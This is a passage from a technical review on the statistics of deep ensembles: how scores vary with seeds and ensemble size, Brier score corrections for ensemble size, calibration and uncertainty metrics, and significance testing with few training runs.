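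Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image model from 90 seeds. The networks all scored about 99.2%, and combining them gained little. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may need members whose performance varies moderately. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that members instead need to disagree on individual images. The fine-tuned networks rarely did so. Those that Banerjee and colleagues list differed from the others on fewer than 50 test images on average.

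### Variation between ensembles with the training data fixed

The members' individual predictions might be usable to estimate how much ensembles vary, even if their scores are not. *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (Lopes, 2019) develops a theory of this for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that vote. Lopes holds the training data fixed and defines the algorithmic variance as the variance in the ensemble's error rate on unlimited data due only to the random choices in training. This is the distribution-wise variance of a whole ensemble.

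The theory measures each finite ensemble against the infinite ensemble. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, likewise treat M networks as a random sample whose average estimates the infinite ensemble's output. For very wide networks and a single input, they prove that the estimate lies within δ of its target with probability 1 − ε if

M > (2Σ/δ²) × ln(1/(√π × ε))

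where Σ is the variance of the members' outputs at that input. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, coming within 0.05 of the infinite ensemble with 95% probability takes 20 members. Coming within 0.025 takes 78, because precision at a single input improves only as 1/√M.

Lopes proves a similar rate for the error of a voting ensemble, using a simplified model of the members. With two classes, say cat and dog, let ϑ(x) be the share of all possible members that would vote "cat" for image x. In the model, each member draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 and votes "cat" for every image whose ϑ(x) is at or above it. The size of the fluctuation then follows in a few steps:

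1. The ensemble labels an image "cat" when more than half the thresholds lie below ϑ(x), which happens when ϑ(x) is above the median threshold.
2. In an infinite ensemble, the median threshold is exactly ½. With M members, it misses ½ by a standard deviation of about 1/(2√M).
3. Images whose ϑ(x) falls between ½ and the actual median get a different label from the one the infinite ensemble would give.
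4. The share of such images is about f(½), the density of images at the boundary, times the size of the miss.

The error rate within a class therefore has a standard deviation of about f(½)/(2√M). This matches the ceiling in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (2013), which shows that the variance cannot exceed f(½)²/(4M) apart from smaller terms. An ensemble with few contested images varies little. Lopes's theorem extends the 1/√M rate to any number of classes and shows that the fluctuations approach a bell curve. (The average error also shifts with M, but only at the faster rate of 1/M.)

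In the model, a member with a low threshold leans towards "cat" on every contested image, so its errors on different images are correlated. This does not suit neural networks well, because errors on different images were almost independent in Jordan's fully trained networks. Independent flips cancel out over unlimited data, so the true error of such ensembles should vary less than the formula suggests.

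### Estimating the variation from a single ensemble

Lopes's bootstrap estimates the variation between ensembles without training a second one. It works as follows:

1. Train M members once and record the label that each gives to every held-out example.
2. Draw M members at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Let the drawn members vote, and compute the error rate of the vote.
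4. Repeat the draw and the vote (Lopes did so 50 times) and take the standard deviation of the error rates.

The ensemble's error bar shrinks as 1/√M, so if it is estimated at 0.3 points for 200 members, it should be about 0.15 points for 800.

To check the method, Lopes trained 1,000 forests of 1,000 trees on each of six data sets and measured how much their errors varied. Forecasts of this variation from the first 200 trees were generally accurate when he scored each tree on the training examples that its random resample had left out. A small held-out set gave estimates that were too high, because two forests of almost equal quality can differ noticeably on a few examples. On census data, he wanted three standard deviations of one class's error to stay below 0.5 points. About 600 trees were enough, but the held-out estimate was about 1,000.

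Every member of a deep ensemble normally trains on the whole training set, so there are no left-out examples and only the held-out version can be used. Its upward bias matters less for a comparison on a fixed test set than it did for Lopes, because noise from a limited test set contributes to the variation in the reported scores.

The small number of members is the more serious problem. A resample of five, drawn with replacement from five members, contains only 3.4 different members on average. In 29% of resamples, one member appears at least three times and outvotes the rest, so the resampled ensemble scores exactly as that single network does. If real ensembles beat single networks by two points, and the other 71% of resamples score like real ensembles, this mixture alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, several times the true spread in most of the examples so far.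 With 200 members, one member almost never holds a majority. Lopes's theorem also concerns large ensembles. Drawing more resamples does not help, because they all reuse the same five networks.

Deep ensembles usually average probabilities instead of counting votes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Convergence of Randomized Ensembles* (Lopes, Wu and Lee, 2019) covers averaged outputs in regression. Its bootstrap draws members in the same way, averages their outputs and computes the squared error. It then gives an upper bound, for example with 90% probability, on how much worse the ensemble is than an infinite one.

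Squared error is easier to handle than votes. Let y be the true value, T the average of the M members' outputs and ϑ the infinite ensemble's output. Expanding the square gives

(y − T)² − (y − ϑ)² = 2(ϑ − y)(T − ϑ) + (T − ϑ)²

Averaged over test points, the term 2(ϑ − y)(T − ϑ) fluctuates around zero by order 1/√M, while the term (T − ϑ)² is never negative and shrinks as 1/M. Neither term jumps at a boundary, so Lopes and colleagues do not need the threshold model. They assume only that the members are independent draws given the training data and that extreme outputs are not too common. Their guarantee may fall short by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors.

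The Brier score is a squared error of averaged probabilities, so with two classes this theory applies to it directly. Accuracy still depends on which class has the highest averaged probability, so the problem at the boundary between classes remains. Averaging reduces this problem at M = 5, because a member drawn three times has 60% of the weight but no longer determines every label. The estimate still rests on five networks, which are too few for the guarantee to mean much.

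### Five hundred ensembles of each size

Banerjee and colleagues measured the variation directly, using networks small enough to train in large numbers. The networks classified images from eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as vehicles or animals, with 40,000 images for training and 8,000 for testing. They trained 1,600 networks for 50 epochs each and kept 800 as a reference. From the other 800, they drew 500 random ensembles of each size. Each ensemble averaged its members' logit gaps. A logit gap is the difference between a network's scores for the two classes before it converts them into probabilities.

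The table below gives their results for seven of the nine sizes, with two calculated columns for comparison. One is 0.56, the standard deviation of single networks, divided by √M. The other is an upper bound on test-set noise, explained below.

| M | Mean accuracy, % | Standard deviation over ensembles, in points | 0.56/√M | Ceiling on test-set noise | Ensembles that pass the reliability test, % |
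|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.85 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 92.03 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 89.2 |
| 10 | 92.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 96.8 |
| 20 | 92.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 99.4 |
| 30 | 92.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 100 | 92.23 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 200 | 92.24 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 100 |

Dividing the members' standard deviation by √M overestimates the variation among small ensembles and underestimates it among large ones. Two ensembles of five from this recipe typically differ by 0.18 × √2, or about 0.25 points, which is more than method B's 0.2-point lead over method A. Small ensembles are worse on average, but they vary so much that a lucky one can beat ensembles of 200, and an ensemble of three had one of the highest accuracies in the experiment.

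### Why the variation falls slowly

The standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.8 between 3 and 10 members, matching a 1/√M rate, but by a factor of only 1.75 between 10 and 100 members, where that rate would give 3.2.

The finite test set probably explains most of this. Replacing the members of a large ensemble with new ones shifts the averaged output for each image by an amount of order 1/√M. Only images within about that distance of the decision boundary can change their predicted label, so the number of such images also shrinks as 1/√M. If they flip independently, the variance of the test score is proportional to their number, and the standard deviation shrinks as one over the fourth root of M. Ten times as many members would then reduce the standard deviation by a factor of 1.78, close to the measured 1.75.

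The churn figures that Banerjee and colleagues report allow a second check. Churn is the number of test images on which two classifiers give different labels. Compared with an ensemble of 800, the average churn was 191 images for ensembles of three and 39 for ensembles of 100. With two classes, exactly one of the two classifiers is right whenever they disagree. If disagreements are independent across images, the variance of the number of correct answers is again a sum of terms rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), where rᵢ is now the probability that an ensemble disagrees with the large one on image i. This variance cannot exceed the sum of the rᵢ, which is the average churn. For M = 100, the standard deviation is therefore at most √39, or about 6.2 images, which is 0.08 percentage points on a test set of 8,000.

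From 20 members upwards, the measured standard deviation equals this ceiling to two decimal places. This match makes the explanation look slightly better than it is, because noise from independent flips should be below the ceiling. If images lie evenly on both sides of the boundary and output fluctuations are normally distributed, the noise is about 84% of the ceiling, which would account for roughly two-thirds of the variance at M = 100.

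At M = 3, the measured 0.25 points are well above the ceiling of 0.17, so independent flips cannot be the only cause, and some ensembles of three really are better than others. This is probably because the single networks differ in quality. At 9.2% error, the two-class formula puts their test-set noise at 0.24 points, but they vary by 0.56, and the weakest scored 88.5%, more than two points below average. Jordan found similar extra variance in networks trained only briefly. As an ensemble grows, the effect of a poor member shrinks quickly while test-set noise shrinks slowly, so test-set noise comes to make up most of the variation.

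With a fixed test set, very large ensembles are therefore an inefficient way to make scores repeatable. By the fourth-root rule, halving the standard deviation takes sixteen times as many members, whereas halving the standard error by averaging the scores of separate ensembles takes four times as many ensembles.

### What the advice to use thirty members rests on

Banerjee and colleagues recommend at least 30 members for an ensemble that reliably represents the training procedure. They base this number on the distribution of logit gaps over the test set, not on accuracy. They compare each ensemble's distribution with the average distribution of the 800 reference networks and measure the share of outputs that must be discounted for the two to match under a statistical test. An ensemble passes if that share is at most 5%. Thirty is the smallest size they tried at which all 500 ensembles passed.

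The number of members required depends on the test and on the share of ensembles that must pass it. With ten members, 96.8% of ensembles already passed. Under the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions without discounting any outputs, about 100 members would have been needed. The criterion also does not use the correct labels, so an ensemble can pass it and still be less accurate than one that fails.

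Someone who only wants accuracy has little reason to follow the advice, because going from 5 to 30 members took six times the training and raised mean accuracy by 0.18 points. Going on to 200 added another 0.03. The case for more members is stronger for someone who cares about calibration, because between 5 and 30 members the standard deviation of the ECE fell from 0.0037 to 0.0014, a factor of 2.6, while that of accuracy fell by a factor of 1.8. The figure of 30 comes from one small network on one two-class task, and larger networks may need more or fewer.

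### Ensembles drawn from one pool

Five hundred separate ensembles of 100 members would have required 50,000 networks. Banerjee and colleagues instead drew overlapping ensembles from a pool of 800. Two random ensembles of M members from a pool of N networks share M²/N members on average. With 800 networks, two ensembles of three almost never share a member, but two ensembles of 200 share 50 on average.

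Overlap makes ensembles look more alike than freshly trained ones would be. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple average of M independent numbers, each with variance σ². Fresh averages have variance σ²/M. Two averages from the same pool have a covariance of σ²/N because of the numbers they share, and this common part does not show up as a difference between them. The variance that remains visible within the pool is

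σ²/M − σ²/N = (σ²/M) × (1 − M/N)

A researcher can form 252 different ensembles of five from ten networks, but any two share 2.5 members on average. For a simple average of the members' scores, this overlap halves the variance compared with ensembles of newly trained networks, so the standard deviation is about 29% too small. This factor is only a guide for ensemble accuracy, which is not a simple average. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, overlap has a negligible effect on the variance at M = 3 and reduces it by about a quarter at M = 200. Overlap therefore makes the decline in spread in their table look steeper than it is, and cannot explain why the decline is slow.

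A worse mistake is to count the 252 subsets as replicates and divide their standard deviation by √252. For a simple average, the mean over all subsets is the mean of the ten networks, whose standard error is σ/√10, or 0.32σ. Dividing the subsets' standard deviation by √252 gives 0.02σ, which is about sixteen times too small.

Subsets of the ten networks are still useful for estimating the average score of a five-member ensemble. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) restates Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 result that, under broad conditions, the average over all subsets has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. It is therefore at least as precise as the average of two separate ensembles of five. Once all 252 subsets have been averaged, only newly trained networks can make the estimate more precise.

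*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studies ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It computes its error bars over subsets of the trained models. For ensembles of two, it reports the standard deviation over all ten pairs from five models. By the simple-average formula, the variance among those pairs is about 60% of the variance among freshly trained pairs. Five models can form at most two pairs that share no member, so the ten scores amount to about two independent replicates.

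## How the number of members changes the score

Ensembles of the same size score differently because of their seeds. Adding members changes the average score, and it does so more for some methods than for others. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse when a researcher trains five members of each instead of three. For the Brier score, a short calculation gives the exact size of the change.

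### Why the Brier score falls as 1/M

Take one test image and one class, and let y be 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Each network outputs a probability for the class. Over all the networks that a training recipe could produce from different seeds, this probability has a mean μ and a variance σ². The infinite ensemble outputs exactly μ. An ensemble of M independent members outputs an average p̄, which also has mean μ but has the smaller variance σ²/M. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

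E[(p̄ − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²/M

The Brier score adds these squared errors over the classes and averages them over the test images. Let B∞ be the score of the infinite ensemble, and let V be the variance σ², added and averaged in the same way. Then

expected Brier score at size M = B∞ + V/M

A single network has an expected score of B∞ + V, and averaging can lower it by at most V. An ensemble of M members achieves 1 − 1/M of that reduction, which is 50% with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Going from five members to ten doubles the training compute but lowers the expected score by only another tenth of V.

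Meteorologists knew this formula long before deep ensembles. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, trace it to a 2001 paper by Richardson. Each member of a weather ensemble is a simulation that either produces an event, such as rain, or does not, and the forecast probability is the share of members that do. If a member produces rain with probability Q, its yes-or-no output has variance Q(1 − Q), and V is the average of that variance over all forecasts. Neural networks output probabilities instead of a yes or no, so their V is usually smaller, but the derivation is the same.

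Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested the formula on deep ensembles. They trained 100 networks for each combination of two architectures, five widths and three image data sets, 3,000 in all. The measured Brier scores and the 1/M curve overlap almost completely. Their proof assumes that each network gives the correct class a probability of either 0 or 1, an assumption the derivation above does not need.

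Members that share a pretrained model are not independent. Ferro and colleagues cite a 2007 extension that requires only exchangeable members, meaning that swapping their labels would make no statistical difference. V then includes only the variance that the members do not share, while their shared error stays in B∞ however many members the ensemble has. If networks are fine-tuned from one checkpoint, a small V/M therefore means that adding more of them would help little, though members from separate pretraining runs might still help a lot.

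Some ensembles do not meet even this weaker condition. Networks saved at successive stages of one training run are not interchangeable, and neither are the members of an ensemble that mixes architectures in a fixed order. No general formula can predict the effect of adding another member to these ensembles.

### Estimating the score of the infinite ensemble

A researcher who has trained M networks can compute two Brier scores. The ensemble's score has an expected value of B∞ + V/M. The mean of the members' individual scores has an expected value of B∞ + V. Multiplying the first by M and subtracting the second cancels V and leaves (M − 1) × B∞, so

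estimate of B∞ = (M × ensemble score − mean member score)/(M − 1)

This estimate is unbiased for any M of at least 2. It still varies from one set of networks to the next, so replicates are useful, as they are for any other score.

The same two scores give an estimate of V, which is their difference (mean member score minus ensemble score) multiplied by M/(M − 1). The predicted score of an ensemble of any other size K is then the estimate of B∞ plus V/K. This works for any published table that gives both scores. V depends only on how much the members' predictions vary, not on the correct labels, so a researcher can also estimate it from unlabelled images.

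In weather forecasting, the corrected score belongs to a family called fair scores. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, credits the idea to Fricker and colleagues (2013). A score is fair if its expected value is best when the ensemble's members come from the same distribution as the weather, a condition the ordinary Brier score does not meet.

Suppose it rains on a quarter of all days. A single member that predicts rain at random on a quarter of days has an expected Brier score of 3/8. A member that never predicts rain scores 1/4, which is better, although it misrepresents the climate. Never predicting rain is still best with two members, but the best rate for each member rises to 17% of days with four members and 21% with eight. Only the corrected score is best when members predict rain on 25% of days for every ensemble size. When members give a yes or no, Ferro's corrected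 score is identical to the formula above.

The ordinary Brier score of a small ensemble of neural networks favours methods whose members vary little. The correction removes this advantage and needs only two networks. Wang and Wang used what is in effect the correction for M = 2 to estimate the limit from pairs of networks, and found that a pair accurately predicted the score of a very large ensemble.

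### A ranking that reverses between three members and five

In the invented example below, method A has a limit of 0.080 and V = 0.02, while method B has a limit of 0.083 and V = 0.01. A's members are individually worse than B's, but they differ more from one another, so averaging helps A more.

| M | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0930 | B |
| 2 | 0.0900 | 0.0880 | B |
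| 3 | 0.0867 | 0.0863 | B |
| 4 | 0.0850 | 0.0855 | A |
| 5 | 0.0840 | 0.0850 | A |
| 10 | 0.0820 | 0.0840 | A |
| Infinite | 0.0800 | 0.0830 | A |

The two curves cross where the difference in V/M equals the difference between the limits, which here happens at M = 0.01/0.003, or about 3.3 members.

More replicates cannot remove this effect. If a researcher trained a thousand ensembles of three with each method, the averages would settle at 0.0867 for A and 0.0863 for B, and she would be nearly certain that B is better, even though A is better with ensembles of five. The correction uses the same three-member data and gives the right order for large ensembles, because (3 × 0.0867 − 0.1000)/2 is 0.080 for A, and the same calculation gives 0.083 for B.

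Whether to correct the score for the number of members depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who can run only three networks should choose B. According to its manual, *Ensemble forecasts*, the scoringrules software scores the ensemble uncorrected by default, because a person making a decision has only the members at hand. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends correcting when the forecasting systems have different ensemble sizes, or when the interest lies in the distribution that the members come from. Most papers on uncertainty methods fall under the latter case, since they present a method as better in general and few limit the claim to three members.

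### What happens to accuracy

No exact formula of this kind exists for accuracy, because an extra member changes the score only when it changes a predicted label. Suppose the members vote between two classes and 60% of all possible members would get a certain image right. A single network is right with probability 0.60, a vote of three with probability 0.648 and a vote of five with probability 0.683. An infinite ensemble is always right. If only 40% of members would get the image right, the probability falls from 0.40 for a single network to 0.352 for three and 0.317 for five, and an infinite ensemble is always wrong.

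*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves a general version of this. Once an ensemble is large enough, adding members lowers its expected classification error on an image if the infinite ensemble would label that image correctly, and raises it if the infinite ensemble would label it incorrectly. Accuracy usually improves overall because the infinite ensemble labels more images correctly than incorrectly.

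Over a whole population of images, the gains and losses largely cancel near the boundary between classes. Lopes cites results for two-class voting ensembles showing that, under certain conditions, the expected error with M members differs from the error of an infinite ensemble by c/M plus smaller terms, where c depends on the training data. He warns against choosing an ensemble size from this average alone, because the error of a single ensemble fluctuates by more than this difference.

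Published figures fit a 1/M curve well, even for ensembles that average probabilities. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, one network had an error of 22.2% and five had 19.1%. A 1/M curve through those two points predicts 18.7% for ten members, which matches the measured error, and approaches 18.3% as the number of members grows.

Banerjee and colleagues drew 500 ensembles of each size, which allows another check. If the gap to the limit is proportional to 1/M, the gap multiplied by M should be constant. With the mean accuracy of 200-member ensembles as the limit, the product is 1.2 points at M = 3, 1.1 at 5, 1.3 at 10, 1.4 at 20 and 0.9 at 30. Rounding in the published accuracies can account for most of the differences at the larger sizes.

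A method's lead in accuracy, like its lead in the Brier score, can shrink as the number of members M grows. Allen-Zhu and Li's distilled networks beat ordinary ones by 2.24 percentage points as single networks but by 0.18 points as ensembles of ten. Extrapolating both results with a 1/M curve gives an accuracy of about 85.0% for both methods with infinitely many members.

### Log-likelihood and power laws

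Suppose that the probability of the correct class has mean μ and variance σ² across members. Expanding the negative log-likelihood, −ln p̄, around μ gives a linear term, which averages to zero, and a quadratic term, which does not:

expected loss at size M ≈ −ln μ + σ²/(2μ²M)

In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020), Lobacheva and colleagues prove that for a single test example the expected loss approaches −ln μ as a power law in M. This result led them to investigate when the loss over a whole data set also follows a power law. Wang and Wang call the power law fully empirical, although the single-example result is proved.

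Dividing by μ² gives great weight to images whose correct class receives little probability. If members give that class a probability of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the finite size of a five-member ensemble adds 0.016 to the loss. If they give it 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it adds 0.1, about six times as much, although the members disagree less. The expansion also becomes inaccurate for such images. Wang and Wang had to cap each image's contribution to keep these images from dominating the estimate, and even then their curve was slightly off for the smallest ensembles.

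The Brier score correction is therefore only approximate for the log-likelihood, and it works better at M = 10 than at M = 3. Meteorologists have worked on more precise corrections. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* presents a corrected logarithmic score. Unlike the standard score, it ranked ensembles from physical models above ensembles based on past climate, whatever their size. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) studies how ensemble size affects the score for forecasts issued as multivariate normal distributions.

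### Does Jensen's inequality explain the gain?

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are convex losses, which means their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of an averaged prediction is no higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Researchers often use this to explain why ensembles succeed. In the formula for the Brier score, V is the exact size of the gap between the members' average score and the score of the infinite ensemble.

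Wang and Wang reject this explanation. They argue that an ensemble is worth having if it beats every one of its members, but Jensen's inequality guarantees only that it beats their average. They add that the inequality holds for any group of models, good or bad, even though averaging a random group is not always wise.

Wang and Wang offer a different explanation, which they call distributional equivalence. They collected the probabilities that each of 100 networks assigned to the correct class across the test images, then compared these distributions for all 4,950 pairs of networks. The distributions were nearly identical, even though the networks assigned quite different probabilities to the same image. Wang and Wang prove that if the distributions are exactly equal, the infinite ensemble does at least as well as its best member.

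This fills a gap in the usual explanation but still relies on Jensen's inequality. Wang and Wang prove that if every member has the same distribution of probabilities, every member has the same average loss. The best member is then no better than the average member, so Jensen's guarantee about the average applies to every member. Wang and Wang's printed proof of the theorem takes a different route, and one of its steps appears to use the inequality in the wrong direction for a convex loss. The theorem is still true, because it follows from equal losses and Jensen's inequality.

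*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* proves that for convex losses and exchangeable members, the expected loss never rises as members are added. Jensen's inequality is enough to show why, although Wang and Wang consider the improvement unrelated to it. Leaving out each member of an ensemble of four in turn gives four ensembles of three, whose predictions average to the prediction of the full ensemble. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble of four therefore has a loss no higher than the average loss of the ensembles of three.

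They are right that ensembles can improve results even when the loss isn't convex, as they do with accuracy. Their condition is also worth checking in practice. Networks of the kind they trained have nearly equal scores, but one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning models scored more than seven points below the other two. When seeds produce members this unequal, beating the average member means little, and a bad member can make a small ensemble score lower than its best member.

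### Counting a method's worth in deep ensemble members

The flattening curve makes differences between methods hard to interpret. A gain of 0.001 in the Brier score may be worth one extra member or thirty, depending on where on the curve it falls. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed to measure other methods in deep ensemble members. Their deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs as well as the method in question:

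DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL of a deep ensemble of l ≥ CLL of the method with k samples

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, averaged over runs. The k samples are the predictions that the method averages, such as those from k passes through one network with dropout still active. Ashukha and colleagues interpolated linearly between whole numbers of members, so a method can have a DEE of 2.5.

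They applied the measure to several well-known architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Even when averaging dozens of samples, many popular methods did no better than a deep ensemble of a few members. Dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation, which all draw their samples around a single trained network, came last. Methods that collect networks along one training path while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate came second to deep ensembles. The DEE of these methods grew almost in proportion to the number of samples on the two CIFAR data sets.

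The comparison holds the number of predictions at test time equal. This favors deep ensembles because each member takes a full training run, while dropout gets all its samples from one. A high DEE can also be a sign of a weak baseline. One method reached a DEE of 100 with only about 70 samples, and Ashukha and colleagues suspected that their deep ensemble's members had not trained long enough.

Large values of DEE are imprecise because the 1/M curve is nearly flat when M is large. With V = 0.02, as for method A, going from 20 members to 50 improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0006. The curve for the log-likelihood flattens in the same way, so a tiny error in a score can change a large DEE by dozens of members. Ashukha and colleagues therefore plotted a band around each DEE, based on the standard deviation of the deep ensemble's score.

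### Temperature before likelihood

DEE uses a calibrated log-likelihood because the ordinary one depends on both how well a model ranks the classes and how confident it is. A model may rank them well but be too confident or too cautious throughout. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's outputs by a single number T before they become probabilities. If an ensemble has already averaged the probabilities, the equivalent is to raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.10, and the predicted class stays the same.

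Because temperature scaling takes almost no compute, Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare likelihoods only after giving every method its best temperature. Otherwise the ranking can be arbitrary. On ImageNet, they gave each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped version of the test image. This raised accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood measured without temperature scaling. With temperature scaling, the ensemble had a better log-likelihood with varied crops than without them.

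Choosing T on the same images used to compute the score would make every method look better than it is. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set into random halves, chose T on one half and computed the score on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

The best temperature can change as an ensemble grows. Lobacheva and colleagues show that each fixed temperature has its own asymptotic power law, and that the calibrated loss follows whichever of these curves is lowest at each ensemble size. At some temperatures, the power law's coefficient may be negative, so the loss rises as members are added. A researcher who fixes the temperature at an unsuitable value could conclude that extra members do harm.

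The cell-type ensembles that Saran and colleagues trained in 2026 were still underconfident. On balanced data, they were right 99% of the time, but their average confidence was only 75%. As a result, deep ensembles had the worst log-likelihood and Brier score of the three methods, although all three were about equally accurate. A suitable temperature would probably have removed much of the difference. The published ranking reflects calibration more than how well each method distinguishes certain from uncertain cells.

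### Calibration error and the detection of mistakes

Ashukha and colleagues advise against using the expected calibration error (ECE) to rank models, although it measures calibration directly. One reason is that it is biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence. The share of correct predictions has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the gap between accuracy and confidence in this bin averages about 3 points even though the true gap is zero. Gaps in different bins cannot cancel because the ECE takes their absolute values.

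The bias also depends on how a model's confidence is spread over the bins. A model that is nearly always 99% confident puts most predictions in one large bin, where chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller than for an ensemble whose confidence spreads over many bins. Averaging more members usually lowers confidence on images the members disagree on, so the bias can also change with M.

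A model can have a low ECE without being useful. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated, even though it has learned nothing. The Brier score and the log-likelihood both penalise this model.

Ashukha and colleagues raise a separate objection to using the AUROC to measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. Each model makes different mistakes, so each model's score comes from a different detection task. In an invented example, network A mislabels 100 blurred photographs, all with higher uncertainty than any of its correct predictions, and 10 sharp ones with uncertainty typical of its correct predictions. Its AUROC is (100 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/110, or about 0.95. Network B mislabels only the same 10 sharp photographs. Its AUROC is about 0.5, although it makes 100 fewer mistakes.

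The same thing can happen within one method as M grows. If extra members correct the mistakes that were easy to detect, the AUROC for the remaining mistakes may fall even though the ensemble improves. Ashukha and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against the share of predictions the model declines to make, starting with the least certain. The area under that curve is a single number for comparing models.

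The AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs does not usually have this problem, because every model has to separate the same two groups. Saran and colleagues used it to test whether models trained on human sequences assigned higher uncertainty to coronavirus sequences. Dropout reached 0.89, Bayesian neural networks 0.87 and deep ensembles 0.84, and these scores can be compared directly. Ashukha and colleagues mention an exception for adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters the inputs separately for each model.

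### How many members a measure of disagreement needs

An uncertainty score based on disagreement, usually the standard deviation of the members' predicted probabilities, demands more of a small ensemble than the average prediction does. If predictions across seeds follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from M members has a relative error of about

1/√(2(M − 1))

The relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 35% for five members, 24% for ten and still 13% for thirty. If five members have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.06 to 0.29.

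Probabilities near 0 or 1 are often far from normally distributed, which can make the problem worse. Suppose that, for some input, nine networks in ten agree and the tenth gives a completely different answer. An ensemble of five has a 59% chance of containing no such network, in which case its members appear to agree perfectly.

Many uses only require ranking the inputs by uncertainty, for example to send the most uncertain tenth to a human expert. The ranking can be fairly stable even when the individual values are not, because standard deviations often differ between inputs by far more than 35%. In Saran and colleagues' ensembles, the median standard deviation was about 0.002 for familiar human sequences and 0.15 for coronavirus sequences.

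Saran and colleagues measured how many members it takes to get a stable ranking. They trained ensembles of ten members to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA, ranked the test sequences by how much the members disagreed, and repeated the ranking with only some of the members. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of sequences that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

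| Members used, out of ten | Mean Kendall's tau with the full ensemble | Lowest value | Pairs in the same order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 88.5% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 91.5% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% |

They conclude that the ranking is stable from five members. The figures are somewhat flattering, because the five members are also half of the ensemble that serves as the reference. A rough calculation shows by how much. Under normality, the logarithm of a standard deviation from five of the ten members typically differs by 0.26 from that of all ten. Between two separate ensembles of five, the typical difference is 0.50. The share of pairs that change places grows roughly in proportion, from 5% to 9.5%, so two separate ensembles of five would have a tau of about 0.81. (Starting from the result for five members, the same reasoning predicts 0.83 for three members out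 of ten, which is the value that Saran and colleagues measured.)

The overlap also affects comparisons with other methods. Bayesian neural networks needed 50 passes to reach a tau of 0.93, and dropout needed 50 to reach 0.91, both measured against a ranking from 100 passes. For all three methods, then, half of the predictions agreed with the full set at a tau of 0.90 or slightly more. These results do not show that five ensemble members are equivalent to about 50 passes, or that one method's ranking stabilizes faster than another's.

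A stable ranking by uncertainty can be a poor guide to mistakes. In the cell-type task, 93% of the cells in the ensemble's most uncertain tenth belonged to a single type, and only 0.6% of the cells in that tenth were misclassified, compared with 1.1% of all test cells. Adding members would make such a ranking more repeatable but no better at finding errors.

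## Testing a difference between two methods with few runs

With a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, as in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, two identical methods differ by more than 0.2 points in about a third of one-run comparisons. Significance tests account for this noise by computing a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, which should limit false alarms to one in twenty comparisons of equal methods. With three to five runs, some common tests produce more false alarms than that, and others can never reach significance.

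### What the claim covers

The right test depends on what "B is better than A" means. The narrowest claim is about two particular trained networks. Only the choice of test images is then random, so resampling the images is enough. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that the test data are the only source of variation when the models come ready-made, for example through a paid service.

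Most papers make a claim about methods, and testing it requires new training runs. Knopov and Shvai show that a claim about one fixed test set needs only new runs. A claim about new images from the same source must also account for the chance that the test images happen to suit one method. Resampling the images can estimate that uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how the methods would compare on other benchmarks.

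The number of seeds a comparison needs can depend heavily on the scope of the claim. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent to find a ball in small grid worlds and tested them on 64 maps. He estimates that measuring the gap between them to within 5 percentage points takes 21 seeds if the claim is about those 64 maps, and 178 if it is about new maps from the same generator. The second number is larger because each seed only adds another run on the same 64 maps, so adding maps would be far more efficient.

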